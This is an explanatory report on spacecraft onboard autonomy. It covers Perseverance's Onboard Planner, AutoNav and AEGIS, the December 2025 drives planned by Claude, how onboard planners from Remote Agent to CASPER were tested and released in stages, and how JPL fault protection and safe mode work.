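- the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the software blocks or aborts it
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount
- a timer runs out, roughly once an hour while the rover is awake

Perseverance's onboard planner generates about 15 schedules per sol. Generating one can take tens of seconds when other software is busy, so the planner needs a commit window, as CASPER did.

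### Small adjustments once a second

Running the scheduler for every small delay would take processor time from other software. The scheduler has priority over the program that finds a path during a drive, so frequent runs could slow the rover down. JPL therefore used a separate program, the plan controller, to handle small deviations. It runs about once a second. Gaines calls its ability to change start times "flexible execution".

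The controller can "pull" an activity forward if the rover is idle and everything the activity needs is ready. It can "push" an activity back if, for example, the motors are still too cold or the previous activity has not finished. Neither change requires a new schedule. If an activity waits too long, the controller vetoes it, and the scheduler looks for another time within the permitted range. The controller also compares actual temperatures with the forecast and adjusts the heating.

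As on Earth Observing-1, the new software works within older protections. The planner cannot change the times of radio contacts, and its requests to put the rover to sleep go through the same checks as commands from the ground. The rover's existing fault monitors still apply, and JPL added monitors for the battery and for errors in the plan.

### A drive that ends early

*Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a sol on which the rover warms up and drives faster than expected, which leaves room for extra science. The numbers below are invented. The battery is 85% full at 10:00 and must not fall below 40%. The rover uses 10 percentage points of charge an hour while driving and 8 while awake but not driving.

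The plan contains a drive, a mandatory set of pictures to be taken after the drive has finished, and an optional half-hour film of dust devils. The rover may make the film between 13:00 and 15:00, but not while it is driving or taking the pictures.

| Activity | First schedule | Predicted charge afterwards | Actual times | Actual charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 10:00 to 11:00 | 77% | 10:00 to 10:30 | 81% |
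| Drive | 11:00 to 14:00 | 47% | 10:30 to 13:00 | 56% |
| Pictures | 14:00 to 14:30 | 43% | 13:00 to 13:30 | 52% |
| Dust devil film | Left out | 39% if included | 13:30 to 14:00 | 48% |

The scheduler leaves out the film at first because it would take the battery below 40%. At 10:30 the motors are warm, so the controller starts the drive half an hour early. The drive ends at 13:00, an hour ahead of schedule, which triggers a new schedule. The scheduler reads the actual charge, places the pictures, and finds that the film now fits too. The rover goes to sleep at 14:00.

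With a fixed plan, the rover would have waited until 11:00 to drive and until 14:00 to take the pictures. It would have finished at 14:30 with 44% of its charge left and would not have shot a film.

If the drive had run late instead, the planner could have aborted it at a cut-off time the ground team had set. The rover would still have taken the pictures, because they required only that the drive had ended.

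The rover decides whether to carry out optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the ground team leaves these activities out of its energy calculation and relies on the planner to skip any that the rover lacks the energy for. JPL had also intended the planner to check whether there was room for the data, but dropped this check because it offered too little benefit.

The planner does not judge scientific value. Moffi and colleagues quote a scientist who was pleased when a real attempt to film dust devils ran two hours early, at a better time for catching one. The planner moved it only because the rover was free, so the better timing was luck. Scientists who need a particular time of day have to narrow the permitted range of times.

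### The record since October 2023

Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had run 10,688 scheduling cycles and executed 11,864 activities that operators had requested. Under its control the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. By December the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 sols, according to Chien.

The team returned to fixed plans in November 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars, and still uses them for software updates and for recovery from safe mode. No anomaly forced the team to go back to them.

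Gaines attributes five anomaly reports in the first year to flaws in the planner's flight software. Two involved a lost activity, one because the scheduler failed to place it and the other because the software rejected a plan file that had arrived by an unusual route. Moffi and colleagues count 19 anomaly reports by late 2024 for the whole system, including the ground tools.

Heating has caused particular trouble. If the rover is colder than predicted, a longer warm-up can push an activity beyond its permitted time, and the planner drops it. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of leeway, the ground software adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes and warms up sooner. This uses some of the energy the planner is supposed to save. The system also relies on three different models of the rover's power, which Hazelrig and colleagues say the team has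 not reconciled.

The planner's clearest benefit came after failures. On sols 942 and 947, the rover failed to collect a sample, and the planner switched the rover off soon afterwards instead of leaving it awake as long as planned. Moffi and colleagues estimate that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The team could try again the next sol without first using a sol to recharge. Moffi and colleagues also credit the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year.

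Chien reports from an informal analysis that 96% of optional activities succeeded over more than 300 sols, adding about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. This suggests that the ground's energy estimates are still too cautious, because the rover nearly always had enough energy for the optional activities. Operators might have fitted some of them into a fixed plan, so the gain from onboard rescheduling may be less than 7.7%.

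Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a larger figure in October, citing a paper that found a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. Productivity here could mean more activities per sol or fewer sols for the same work, and the two measures would give different results. A gain above 10% is plausible, because the 7.7% covers only optional activities and leaves out the sols saved on recharging. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also report a significant fall in idle time. Any such percentage depends on an estimate of what the rover would otherwise have done, because it cannot repeat a sol under the old method.

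### Choosing a path and choosing a rock

The Onboard Planner decides when a drive starts, but a different program, AutoNav, steers the rover. AutoNav builds a map of the terrain from pairs of camera images and finds a path to the next waypoint, a location chosen on Earth. It avoids obstacles it can recognise by their shape, as well as "keep-out zones" that human drivers marked in advance.

Maimone, Verma and colleagues state in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. But their breakdown to December 2025 shows that the rover drove 31.9 of about 42 kilometres, or 75%, in the mode in which AutoNav chooses the path. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, a record at the time, and AutoNav steered for 403 of them.

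Engineers on the ground can widen or narrow AutoNav's authority by changing a few settings. When Perseverance landed, the software could not choose slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on tests in pure sand. From March to May 2024, the rover could not use AutoNav because the terrain was too steep or too rocky. Engineers raised the limit after simulations, and the rover later climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees with AutoNav.

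Position errors also limit how far the rover can drive on one plan. In February 2026 the rover compared its pictures with an orbital map to correct its position estimate. The software ran the comparison more than once and accepted the result only when two runs agreed, because its processor's memory had become unreliable.

AEGIS, in use on Perseverance since 2022, chooses targets for the rover's SuperCam laser. It finds rocks in a picture, ranks them by criteria that scientists set, and aims the instrument at the best match. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AEGIS works from scientists' preferences and does not set the mission's objectives or explain the geology.

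| Software | What the rover chooses | What the ground sets |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard Planner | When to wake, heat and start; which activities to skip | Activities, time ranges, priorities and energy limits |
| AutoNav | The path to the next waypoint | Waypoints, keep-out zones, limits on tilt and wheel slip |
| AEGIS | Which rock to target | When to look for targets and which kinds of rock to prefer |

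AEGIS comes closest to adding a goal, since it can fire the laser at a rock that nobody on Earth has seen. But it can do so only during an observation that operators have already planned. A poor choice of target wastes a few laser shots, whereas a poor choice of route by AutoNav could leave the rover stuck.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that an AI model had planned on Earth. Human drivers normally choose the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, but for these drives JPL used Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in orbital images and slope data, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

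Engineers ran the resulting commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them to Mars. JPL describes the routes as planned without human input, but human drivers set a short stretch at the start of the 10 December drive, using the rover's pictures. The drive plan also included "keep-in zones", areas that AutoNav was not allowed to leave.

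The simulation tested whether the commands would work with the rover's software. It was less able to show whether the ground was firm, because neither orbital images nor a virtual rover can fully show how loose the sand is. Human planners face the same problem. In autumn 2024 they expected an easy climb up a hillside called Summerland Trail, but the wheels slipped so much that several drives stopped early. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a worse case, in which the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

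The drives changed who planned the route on Earth, but not the rover's authority. The model wrote its waypoints in the markup language that human drivers use, according to R&D World, so the rover received the same kind of instructions as before. AutoNav still chose the path between waypoints, within limits people had set. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) similarly distinguishes this planning on Earth from AEGIS, which selects targets on board.

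The possible benefit so far is less human work, with R&D World reporting an estimate that the method could halve the time needed to plan a route. The two successful drives totalled 456 metres, about 1% of the distance the rover had covered by then, which is too little driving to show whether the model chooses safer or better routes than experienced drivers do. Matt Wallace, manager of JPL's Exploration Systems Office, has suggested putting such systems aboard rovers and other vehicles. A rover that chose its own waypoints would have wider authority, and engineers on Earth could no longer check each route before the drive.

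## How onboard planners are tested and released in stages

Engineers cannot review an onboard planner's commands line by line in advance, as they can with a sequence sent from the ground. Nayak and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to flying Remote Agent, which could respond to an unexpected situation with a sequence that nobody had tested. The teams behind Remote Agent, CASPER and Perseverance's Onboard Planner could not test every situation, so they tested a sample on the ground and planned to hand over control in steps.

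### Many cheap tests and few realistic ones

The Remote Agent team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of Deep Space 1's most realistic testbeds, because tests there ran in real time and other teams needed the same equipment. The team therefore ran most of its tests on cheaper machines.

| Testbed | Flight equipment | Speed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with the team's own simulators | At most a flight processor | Up to 7 times real time | Many normal and faulty situations |
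| Project testbed with official simulators | Processor, memory and data bus | Real time | Six likely or serious faults |
| Two project testbeds with spare hardware | Flight computer and some other hardware | Real time | Planned scenarios, timing and safety |

The team expected results from the cheap machines to hold on the realistic ones, because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on all of them. This expectation was reasonable for checking whether the agent chose the right response, but less reasonable for anything that depended on exact timing, such as the deadlock that halted the first run in flight.

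Each test varied one of the planned scenarios, for instance by changing the goals or the time of a fault. There were about 200 variations for the planner, hundreds of failures for Livingstone and 20 scenarios for the whole system. An automated tool could run the full set in about a week, though people still had to analyse the results. Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months, and that the six fault scenarios on the next testbed up revealed no bugs. Havelund and colleagues report only 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, but agree that the cheap machines exposed most of the problems.

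### What pairwise tests missed

The team chose planner tests so that every pair of values from different parameters occurred together at least once. Three parameters with three values each have 27 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair. The reduction grows with the number of parameters. The Earth Observing-1 team planned to use the same method for CASPER, with 38 parameters describing the satellite's state and its observations. JPL calculates that even two values for each would give about 270 billion combinations. Five values each would give 17,575 pairs, but a single test covers 703 of them because it sets all 38 parameters. The team expected to need fewer than 100 tests.

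Pairwise tests produced most of the 211 problem reports on Remote Agent's planner in 1998. In 1999, however, the team submitted 22 change requests for planner problems found outside the formal tests. In most of these cases the planner worked correctly but ran out of time, partly because the compressed two-day scenario lacked slack.

One of the problems depended on three durations: how long the engine took to start, how long the spacecraft took to turn to the first asteroid, and how long remained until the next period for photographing asteroids. As an invented example, suppose that period begins in 60 minutes and the problem occurs only if the engine start and the turn together take 58 to 62 minutes. Testing every combination of 10- and 30-minute engine starts with 20- and 60-minute turns gives totals of 30, 50, 70 and 90 minutes, so none of the tests would reveal the problem.

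The team had no time to rebuild its tests around the new scenario, so it concentrated on when the planner might have to replan. Engineers studied the model by hand and identified 25 points in time at which the structure of the plan would change. They wrote 88 test cases that started at, near or between those points. The tests exposed two more bugs and led to an estimate that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or roughly a quarter of an hour over the two days. That estimate applies only to the two-day scenario.

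### Why the change board left bugs in place

From January 1999, the Remote Agent team no longer fixed every bug it found. A board of senior members examined each proposed change, down to the lines of code involved, and voted on it. The board received 66 requests and rejected 18, including six of the last ten.

The board became stricter as the flight approached because every fix altered a system that had already passed several rounds of tests. Repeating those tests took time, especially on the realistic testbeds. The board often kept the tested code and chose a scenario and inputs that would not trigger the bug, rather than fly modified code with little evidence that it still worked as a whole. The Deep Space 1 project reasoned similarly in May, when it accepted a new scenario but refused the patch for the deadlock.

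Keeping the spacecraft away from conditions that trigger a bug was sensible for an experiment of a few days. This works only if engineers know what those conditions are and can avoid them, which is harder on a long mission where the planner is supposed to deal with surprises.

### Checking every order of events

The deadlock occurred because the steps of two tasks ran in an unlucky order. Ordinary tests try only some of the possible orders. A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified model of the software can reach and shows the steps leading to any violation of a stated rule.

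In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to part of Remote Agent's executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code, which managed the property locks, to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. They then checked two rules:

- A task must release all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must stop.

Checking the model with SPIN revealed five errors. Four were timing errors that broke one of the rules, and the fifth only made the program repeat some work. The developers thought testing would probably have missed them. Each check took at most 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states, but building the model had taken about 12 person-weeks.

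One of the errors that Havelund and colleagues found in their 1997 study followed the same pattern as the deadlock in flight, and they had recommended the same remedy, a critical section. Their work could not have prevented the deadlock directly, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. In addition, the study was meant to evaluate the method, and its team lacked the resources to check the whole executive.

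After the deadlock, the same NASA group tried to find its cause over a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. Some members read the code on Friday and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model of the suspicious part, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the bug in a much larger program without those clues.

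Model checking also only partly answered the original objection, because it covered how the executive's tasks interacted but not whether the planner's sequences were safe for the spacecraft.

### Earth Observing-1 as its own testbed

When the CASPER team joined Earth Observing-1, the mission had a single testbed with little memory and limited realism. Chien and colleagues report that the project spent several hundred thousand dollars on three better testbeds. The first took six months to arrive, and the last was not fully working for a year.

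Even the new testbeds had no instruments or real data recorder. In flight, the instruments received the command to start recording several seconds late, which mattered because an image lasted only eight seconds. The team changed SCL's model to send the command earlier. It had also guessed how long the image detectors would take, and corrected the figures after flight tests. Sometimes the testbed showed faults that the spacecraft didn't have. During one series of tests, the simulated main computer kept resetting, and engineers had to establish that the fault existed only on the ground. JPL attributes many of the errors in the CASPER and SCL models to wrong assumptions in the simulators.

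The team therefore had to do the final testing on the satellite itself, and they gradually gave the software more authority. The dates come mainly from Chien and colleagues.

| Date | New step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The satellite runs the cloud detector |
| May 2003 | The team tests the route for commands |
| July 2003 | The satellite carries out commands that CASPER generated on the ground |
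| October 2003 | The software takes a calibration image and sends it to Earth by itself |
| January 2004 | It does the same with science images |
| Spring 2004 | It analyses images and chooses follow-up observations |
| September 2004 | It operates for 100 hours |
| November 2004 | It becomes the main operating system |

In the first stage, a cloud detector error could not move the satellite. The team tested the necessary commands before the software began choosing its own follow-up images.

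Each new version of the software needed about 100 system tests, which grew to several hundred runs once the team had investigated the failures. The team later decided that such exhaustive testing took months for little benefit, and tested mainly what had changed. This saved effort, but a change to one part of the software could still break another. In January 2005, for example, a new routine for summarising images overwrote part of CASPER's memory and crashed it.

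### From proof to trial on Mars

For Perseverance, JPL wanted to rule out a problem found in Remote Agent's planner, whose search could run too long. Engineers showed that the size of the input limited the work in each part of the scheduler. To guarantee that the heating-time step would also end, they used a table instead of calculating the times by repeated approximation. The proof guarantees that the scheduler will stop, but not that it will be fast or produce a good schedule. The formula for the running time includes the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number could multiply that part of the work by eight.

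*Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) explains that varying a few standard scenarios, as on Earth Observing-1, was not enough for a rover, because its activities and surroundings are less predictable and each new schedule can change the course of the day. JPL therefore focused its tests on one ability at a time, such as switching between plans, heating equipment or working alongside fault protection. The campaign had 182 test cases, most of them run on workstations at up to eight times real-time speed. Engineers used a full-size twin of the rover for tests with real driving and imaging.

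JPL also had plans from about 500 sols of normal operations. Engineers converted these into the new planner's format and used measured durations, temperatures and battery charges to test it. Because they had so much real data, they dropped a planned campaign of randomly varied tests, which they say would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. The old plans tested familiar work well but were less suited to testing features that fixed plans lacked, such as optional activities.

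Testing of the onboard planner produced 59 problem reports. By February 2025, JPL had recorded six anomalies involving the planner in flight. That is a good result, although JPL was still restricting what the planner could do.

Waldram (2025), in *Operations Rollout*, describes three trials between May and July 2023 in which the planner controlled the rover:

1. For about 30 minutes, it scheduled dummy activities that moved no equipment. It started some early or late and aborted others that ran too long.
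2. It again used dummy activities but also handled radio contacts, sleep, waking and heating.
3. It ran the rover for a whole sol of real science and engineering work.

More than 150 staff also attended seven training sessions in July, with over ten hours of material. In August, operators rehearsed with the rover's twin, using the results of one simulated sol to plan the next. They had to do this on days off because the real rover was still working. For about six months after the changeover, a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined the daily planning and checked the results.

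JPL then released the planner's capabilities in two stages. In the first, activities could vary in start time and duration, but their order stayed fixed. In the second, the planner could also reorder activities, extend drives and add optional work. The first stage built trust, but its restrictions kept the team from using all the time and energy saved, so lifting those restrictions became the main priority.

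Some of the planner's abilities remain switched off, including scheduling activities at preferred times and pausing an activity for a radio pass. JPL judged that they would not be useful enough to justify the cost of testing and preparing them. The cost of testing therefore limits the planner's authority, even where the software could do more.

### Why routine use took 24 years

Remote Agent flew in May 1999, and Perseverance's planner entered routine use in October 2023. In between, CASPER operated Earth Observing-1 for more than 12 years. The other flights were demonstrations, such as MEXEC's roughly two-week trial on ASTERIA in September 2019.

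Advocates of onboard planning partly blame caution for its limited use. JPL argued in its report on Earth Observing-1 that no project manager would consider such software until it had been proven in flight. Besides the technical risk, its team feared that scientists might not want the software even if it worked. The team therefore paid scientists to help develop it and ran far more trials than its agreement required. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem a "trust gap". Operators do not trust autonomous systems that have had too little testing, and without that trust the systems get few chances to be tested.

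This helps explain why planners first flew on missions that could accept more risk. It is less convincing for the years after 2004, when CASPER was building a long record on Earth Observing-1. But that record was only partly relevant to a rover. Earth Observing-1 was in its extended mission, and in 2006 Chien and colleagues already expected future missions to be more cautious.

The rover's operators moved slowly because they had to change how the whole team worked without interrupting the mission. If the planner could not handle every type of sol, they would also have to maintain two sets of tools and procedures, which would increase the risk of sending wrong commands. Scientists also needed assurance that they would still control the content of their observations and when they could take place. The main argument for accepting this disruption was that the planner would save energy, which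 becomes scarcer as the rover's nuclear generator weakens.

JPL had hoped to start using the planner within 90 days of landing, but started more than two years late. It had also hoped to cut daily planning to five hours, but by early 2025 planning took 6.5 hours on average.

JPL began developing the system in 2016 and spent seven of the 24 years building and testing it, so distrust cannot account for all of this delay. Chien and colleagues report that, with long experience on Earth Observing-1, operators were often more willing than some of the developers to push the software further. After the January 2005 crash, the operators suggested restarting it if nobody had found the cause within two weeks.

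### Staged testing of a neural network

Hobbs and colleagues used a similar progression for a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The network, which had learned by trial and error in simulation, had to keep a sensor aimed in a set direction but turn it away whenever the Sun came within 45 degrees. This is a narrower job than planning a day's activities, and pointing errors are usually easier to recover from than thrusting errors.

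The team first ran thousands of simple simulations. It then ran ten tests with the flight processor and eight that added the satellite's attitude control electronics. In every test, the network's commands changed the simulated satellite's motion, which changed the network's next input. Replaying recorded data would not have revealed how one decision affected the next. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of pointing commands. They also showed that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

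In orbit, the network kept the sensor away from the Sun, and the satellite's motion closely matched the ground tests. Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so it is stronger evidence that the simulators are accurate than that the team can predict a flight in advance.

Hobbs and colleagues also argue that ground tests are not enough for such software, and they propose two protections during flight. A "watchdog" predicts when the network's performance will decline, and a "guardrail" changes or replaces unsafe commands. When they applied the watchdog to the flight data, its forecast began to worsen about 350 seconds before the satellite missed its pointing target. The satellite missed because it was correctly avoiding the Sun, so the result is evidence that the watchdog can anticipate a conflict between two requirements,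 not that it can detect a faulty decision. They left the guardrail's results for a later publication.

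## Fault protection: when the spacecraft interrupts its own plan

Managers who hesitated to fly an onboard planner had long accepted fault protection, which lets a spacecraft interrupt its plan when a measurement is abnormal. JPL's Voyager probes, launched in 1977, had it. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the example of Cassini at Saturn. If a valve had failed to close after the spacecraft pressurised its tanks, the pressure could have risen to a catastrophic level before the first warning reached Earth.

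Under the design rules in JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), engineers add an onboard response only if the ground team cannot practically deal with the fault or the fault needs action within two weeks. The ground team handles everything else, including the diagnosis.

### From a bad reading to a response

A monitor is a small program that repeatedly compares a measurement with a threshold. Sensors sometimes produce stray values, so the monitor usually waits for several bad readings in a row before it requests a response. Engineers call this a persistence filter. The monitor in the following invented example reads the battery voltage once a second and has a threshold of 24 volts and a persistence of four readings.

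| Second | Voltage | Bad readings in a row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 22.8 | 1 | |
| 3 | 27.0 | 0 | The count restarts |
| 4 | 23.6 | 1 | |
| 5 | 23.4 | 2 | |
| 6 | 23.1 | 3 | |
| 7 | 22.9 | 4 | The response starts |

If one reading in 100 were wrong at random, a monitor without the filter would raise a false alarm every couple of minutes. A monitor that required four bad readings in a row would do so about once in three years, but it would react to a real fault three seconds later. The filter does not help if the sensor is stuck at a low value, because then every reading is wrong.

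The response is a list of commands that engineers prepared before the fault. The spacecraft might first switch off a camera and check whether the voltage recovers. If it doesn't, the spacecraft takes a more drastic step, such as entering safe mode. JPL recommends ordering responses by increasing severity.

Morgan describes how Cassini would have handled a short circuit in one of its three nuclear generators:

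1. The power system detects that the voltage has stayed too low for the set time.
2. It isolates all three generators and switches off non-essential equipment. Once the voltage is back under control, it switches on the essential equipment, including the main computer.
3. The computer checks each generator and reconnects the two that work.
4. It puts the spacecraft into safe mode.

The power system has to act first because the main computer may have lost power too.

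Cassini responded to a loss of contact in several stages. If no command arrived from Earth for a set time, usually several days, the software put the spacecraft into safe mode, pointed the main antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours for a command. It then swapped radio equipment in stages, waiting five to seven hours after each. Finally, it switched to the other main computer and repeated the cycle until a command arrived. Other responses disable themselves after their last step so that a false alarm cannot trigger them endlessly.

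### Into safe mode and out again

Safe mode first protects the hardware, then the ability to receive commands, then the ability to send data. The spacecraft shuts off its instruments and other non-essential equipment, turns to an orientation that keeps temperatures safe, and typically switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs less precise pointing but carries less data. JPL's rules require the spacecraft to be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks.

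The spacecraft also cancels its running command sequence, because engineers wrote it for a healthy spacecraft. The next command might switch a camera back on while the battery is low, or turn the solar panels away from the Sun. If the sequence and the fault response do not interfere with each other, both can continue, and safe mode may not be necessary.

JPL does not let a fault response restart an ordinary sequence after stopping it. A monitor detects a symptom rather than its cause, so the cause may still be there if the sequence resumes. The sequence would also be out of date, since its commands have fixed times. Ground controllers therefore diagnose the fault, restore the equipment and send new instructions.

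This caution can lead to missed observations. In October 2016, Juno switched off its instruments shortly before its second close pass of Jupiter and made the pass with them off, according to Science News' *Juno spacecraft goes into 'safe mode,' continues to orbit Jupiter*. It can also leave controllers short of time. Cassini entered safe mode just before one of the biggest manoeuvres of its orbital mission, after a power switch tripped and cut off its radio transmitter, according to The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*. Controllers could start work at once because Cassini was already in contact with Earth.

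### When stopping would lose the mission

JPL normally puts the spacecraft's safety first, but during a critical event, such as entering orbit, completing the event takes priority. If the sequence is interrupted, the software restarts it by itself.

Juno had to fire its engine for 35 minutes to enter its planned orbit around Jupiter in July 2016. It needed at least 20 minutes of firing to be captured at all, and 30 to reach a good orbit for science (Lakdawalla 2016, *Timeline of Juno Jupiter Orbit Insertion events*).

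Engineers therefore disabled some features of the main computer during the burn to make an interruption less likely. If the computer restarted anyway, a prepared procedure would reboot it within eight minutes and resume the burn, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

If Cassini's engine had shut down early while braking at Saturn, the computer would have switched to a spare engine to finish the job, Spaceflight Now reported. According to the *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* (2004), controllers activated the critical sequence eight days before the burn and kept other activity to a minimum until then, which left less that could go wrong.

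### New Horizons in July 2015

NASA's New Horizons probe had one chance to observe Pluto, on 14 July 2015. Rogers and Flanigan's *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* describes two sets of rules for serious faults. During cruise, the software would suspend the command sequence, put the spacecraft into a stable spin and wait for ground controllers. In encounter mode, it would handle the fault but keep the sequence running.

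Encounter mode covered the nine-day sequence around the flyby. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, explains why the sequence began seven days before closest approach. The team expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, since an exchange with the spacecraft took 8 hours and 49 minutes. Most of the essential observations began three days before closest approach, so a fault just before the sequence started would still leave enough time to recover before them.

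On 4 July, three days before the sequence was due to start, New Horizons' main computer was writing it to permanent memory while also compressing science data. The two tasks together overloaded the computer, project manager Glen Fountain explained at a briefing (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*). The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode because it was not yet in encounter mode. Controllers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m. (Sky & Telescope, 2015).

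The cause was a timing flaw in the commands from the ground. NASA found no hardware or software fault. Designers don't usually have to make fault protection guard against operator errors, but in this case it guarded against one.

The flyby sequence was due to start at 12:24 p.m. on 7 July. That left time for at most seven exchanges with the spacecraft, even if the team replied immediately each time. Alan Stern, who led the science team, gave up the remaining observations before the flyby so that everyone could work on the recovery. The team could still use the existing flyby sequence, so they loaded it onto the main computer, checked the copy, cleared space on the data recorder and finished compressing the data.

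The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned between 4 July and the end of the close approach. None was essential to its main goals, and the flyby went ahead on 14 July.

If the computer had restarted during the flyby, encounter mode would have returned it to the sequence in about seven minutes. The team had stored the sequence in the permanent memory of both computers and scheduled each essential observation more than once, far enough apart that one restart could not ruin every attempt.

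This authority was narrower than that of Remote Agent or CASPER because the software would have rejoined a fixed timetable instead of making a new plan. Engineers had done the replanning in advance by building in the repeats, and they kept the choice between this sequence and an alternative that used the main antenna as a dust shield for four hours.

Rehearsals on the spacecraft gave better evidence about encounter mode than the safe mode entry on 4 July, which did not test it because the cruise rules were still in force. In 2012 the team rehearsed the 22 hours around closest approach, and in 2013 it rehearsed the full nine days except for the observations looking back towards the Sun.

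### Who may switch a monitor off

JPL's rules provide two ways to switch a response on or off: a command in the stored sequence, or a command sent from the ground or by the fault protection software itself.

JPL aims to leave monitors and responses on for the whole mission, to reduce the risk that one is in the wrong state. Morgan lists exceptions, such as monitors for devices that are not running and monitors that are incompatible with the current sequence. Engineers may also switch protection off for a critical event, when a false alarm could be worse than the fault the monitor is meant to catch.

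Fault protection can easily interrupt a mission that is in no real danger, as it did during Juno's flyby of Earth in October 2013. The spacecraft entered safe mode three times (Bryant, 2017, *Juno's Lessons Learned at Earth Fly-by*).

The first time, Juno was passing through the Earth's shadow on battery power. The operators expected the charge to fall from 50% to 46%, and believed fault protection would react at 38%. The monitor actually reacted to voltage, at a threshold of 28.7 volts. Under the full electrical load, the voltage fell below that while the battery was still about 48% charged.

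The first safe mode helped cause the second by stopping the old sequence, which would have returned the cooler on a star camera to its default setting. The operators' new sequence left the cooler at minus 40 degrees. When Juno turned and the camera warmed up, the cooler drew so much current that the software marked the camera as failed. The team expected the software to switch to the spare camera, but it requested safe mode instead.

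The third safe mode came from a timer that renewed safe mode after 24 hours to keep the spacecraft pointed at the Sun. The operators thought they had reset the timer when they disabled that protection during the first recovery. But its count still included five hours from launch and five from the first safe mode, so it ran out after only 14 hours of the second.

The monitors worked as configured in at least the first and third cases, but the operators had misunderstood the settings. The flyby still sent Juno on towards Jupiter because it relied on gravity. The same misunderstandings could have been much more serious during an engine burn.

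Fault protection can also fail to respond when the spacecraft needs it, because someone has switched a response off or set its threshold too loosely. Reducing false alarms can make these missed faults more common. When a response has severe consequences and a bad sensor could trigger it, JPL wants two independent detectors to agree before the response fires. Suppose each detector raises a false alarm in one case out of 100 and misses one real fault in 100. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 but nearly doubles missed faults, to about two in 100.

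A disabled response, like a missing constraint on Earth Observing-1, may go unnoticed until it is needed. JPL therefore wants telemetry to show which protections are off and what each monitor detects, even while it is disabled. Ideally, it should also show how close each monitor has come to its threshold. Bryant also recommends making every fault protection timer on Juno clearly visible.

Even a response that fires can do harm if the state estimate is wrong, as happened on NASA's NEAR probe and Japan's Hitomi telescope.

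### Plans to reduce the ground's part

JPL is studying whether onboard diagnosis could help a spacecraft handle faults itself and continue with reduced performance, because missions lose useful time when spacecraft enter safe mode unnecessarily.

Fault-protection work for NASA's planned HelioSwarm mission starts at the design stage. HelioSwarm is to study turbulence in the solar wind with a central spacecraft and eight small satellites. According to NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (August 2026), the company Qualtech Systems converted a model of the early design into a model of how its parts could fail. The company's software then listed failures and their effects, recommended where to put sensors, and generated fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes.

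NASA calls the demonstration a success and expects the method to support autonomous missions. So far, the demonstration shows that software can produce these analyses from early design data. NASA does not report that they were more complete than analyses done by hand. It also does not report that the model has diagnosed any faults on board a spacecraft, even simulated ones like those Livingstone diagnosed on Deep Space 1.

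AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to go much further. It says its Autonomy-1 mission will be the first to do all its work without any commands from the ground after it leaves the rocket (Wall, 2026, *'Without a single command from the ground'*). The launch is planned for 2027 on a Stoke Space rocket that has yet to fly. In September, Stoke was aiming for a first launch in early 2027 (Dinner, 2026, *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*).

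Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, a Ukrainian version of Wall's article, describes AstroForge's plan to introduce its decision-making software, Solo, in stages. Solo runs on top of the company's conventional flight software. AstroForge plans to fly it first on DeepSpace-2, an asteroid mission scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, in "shadow mode", which means that Solo will make decisions but the spacecraft will not carry them out. On Autonomy-1, Solo is to control the spacecraft in Earth orbit and operate a NASA science instrument, while the ground only receives data.

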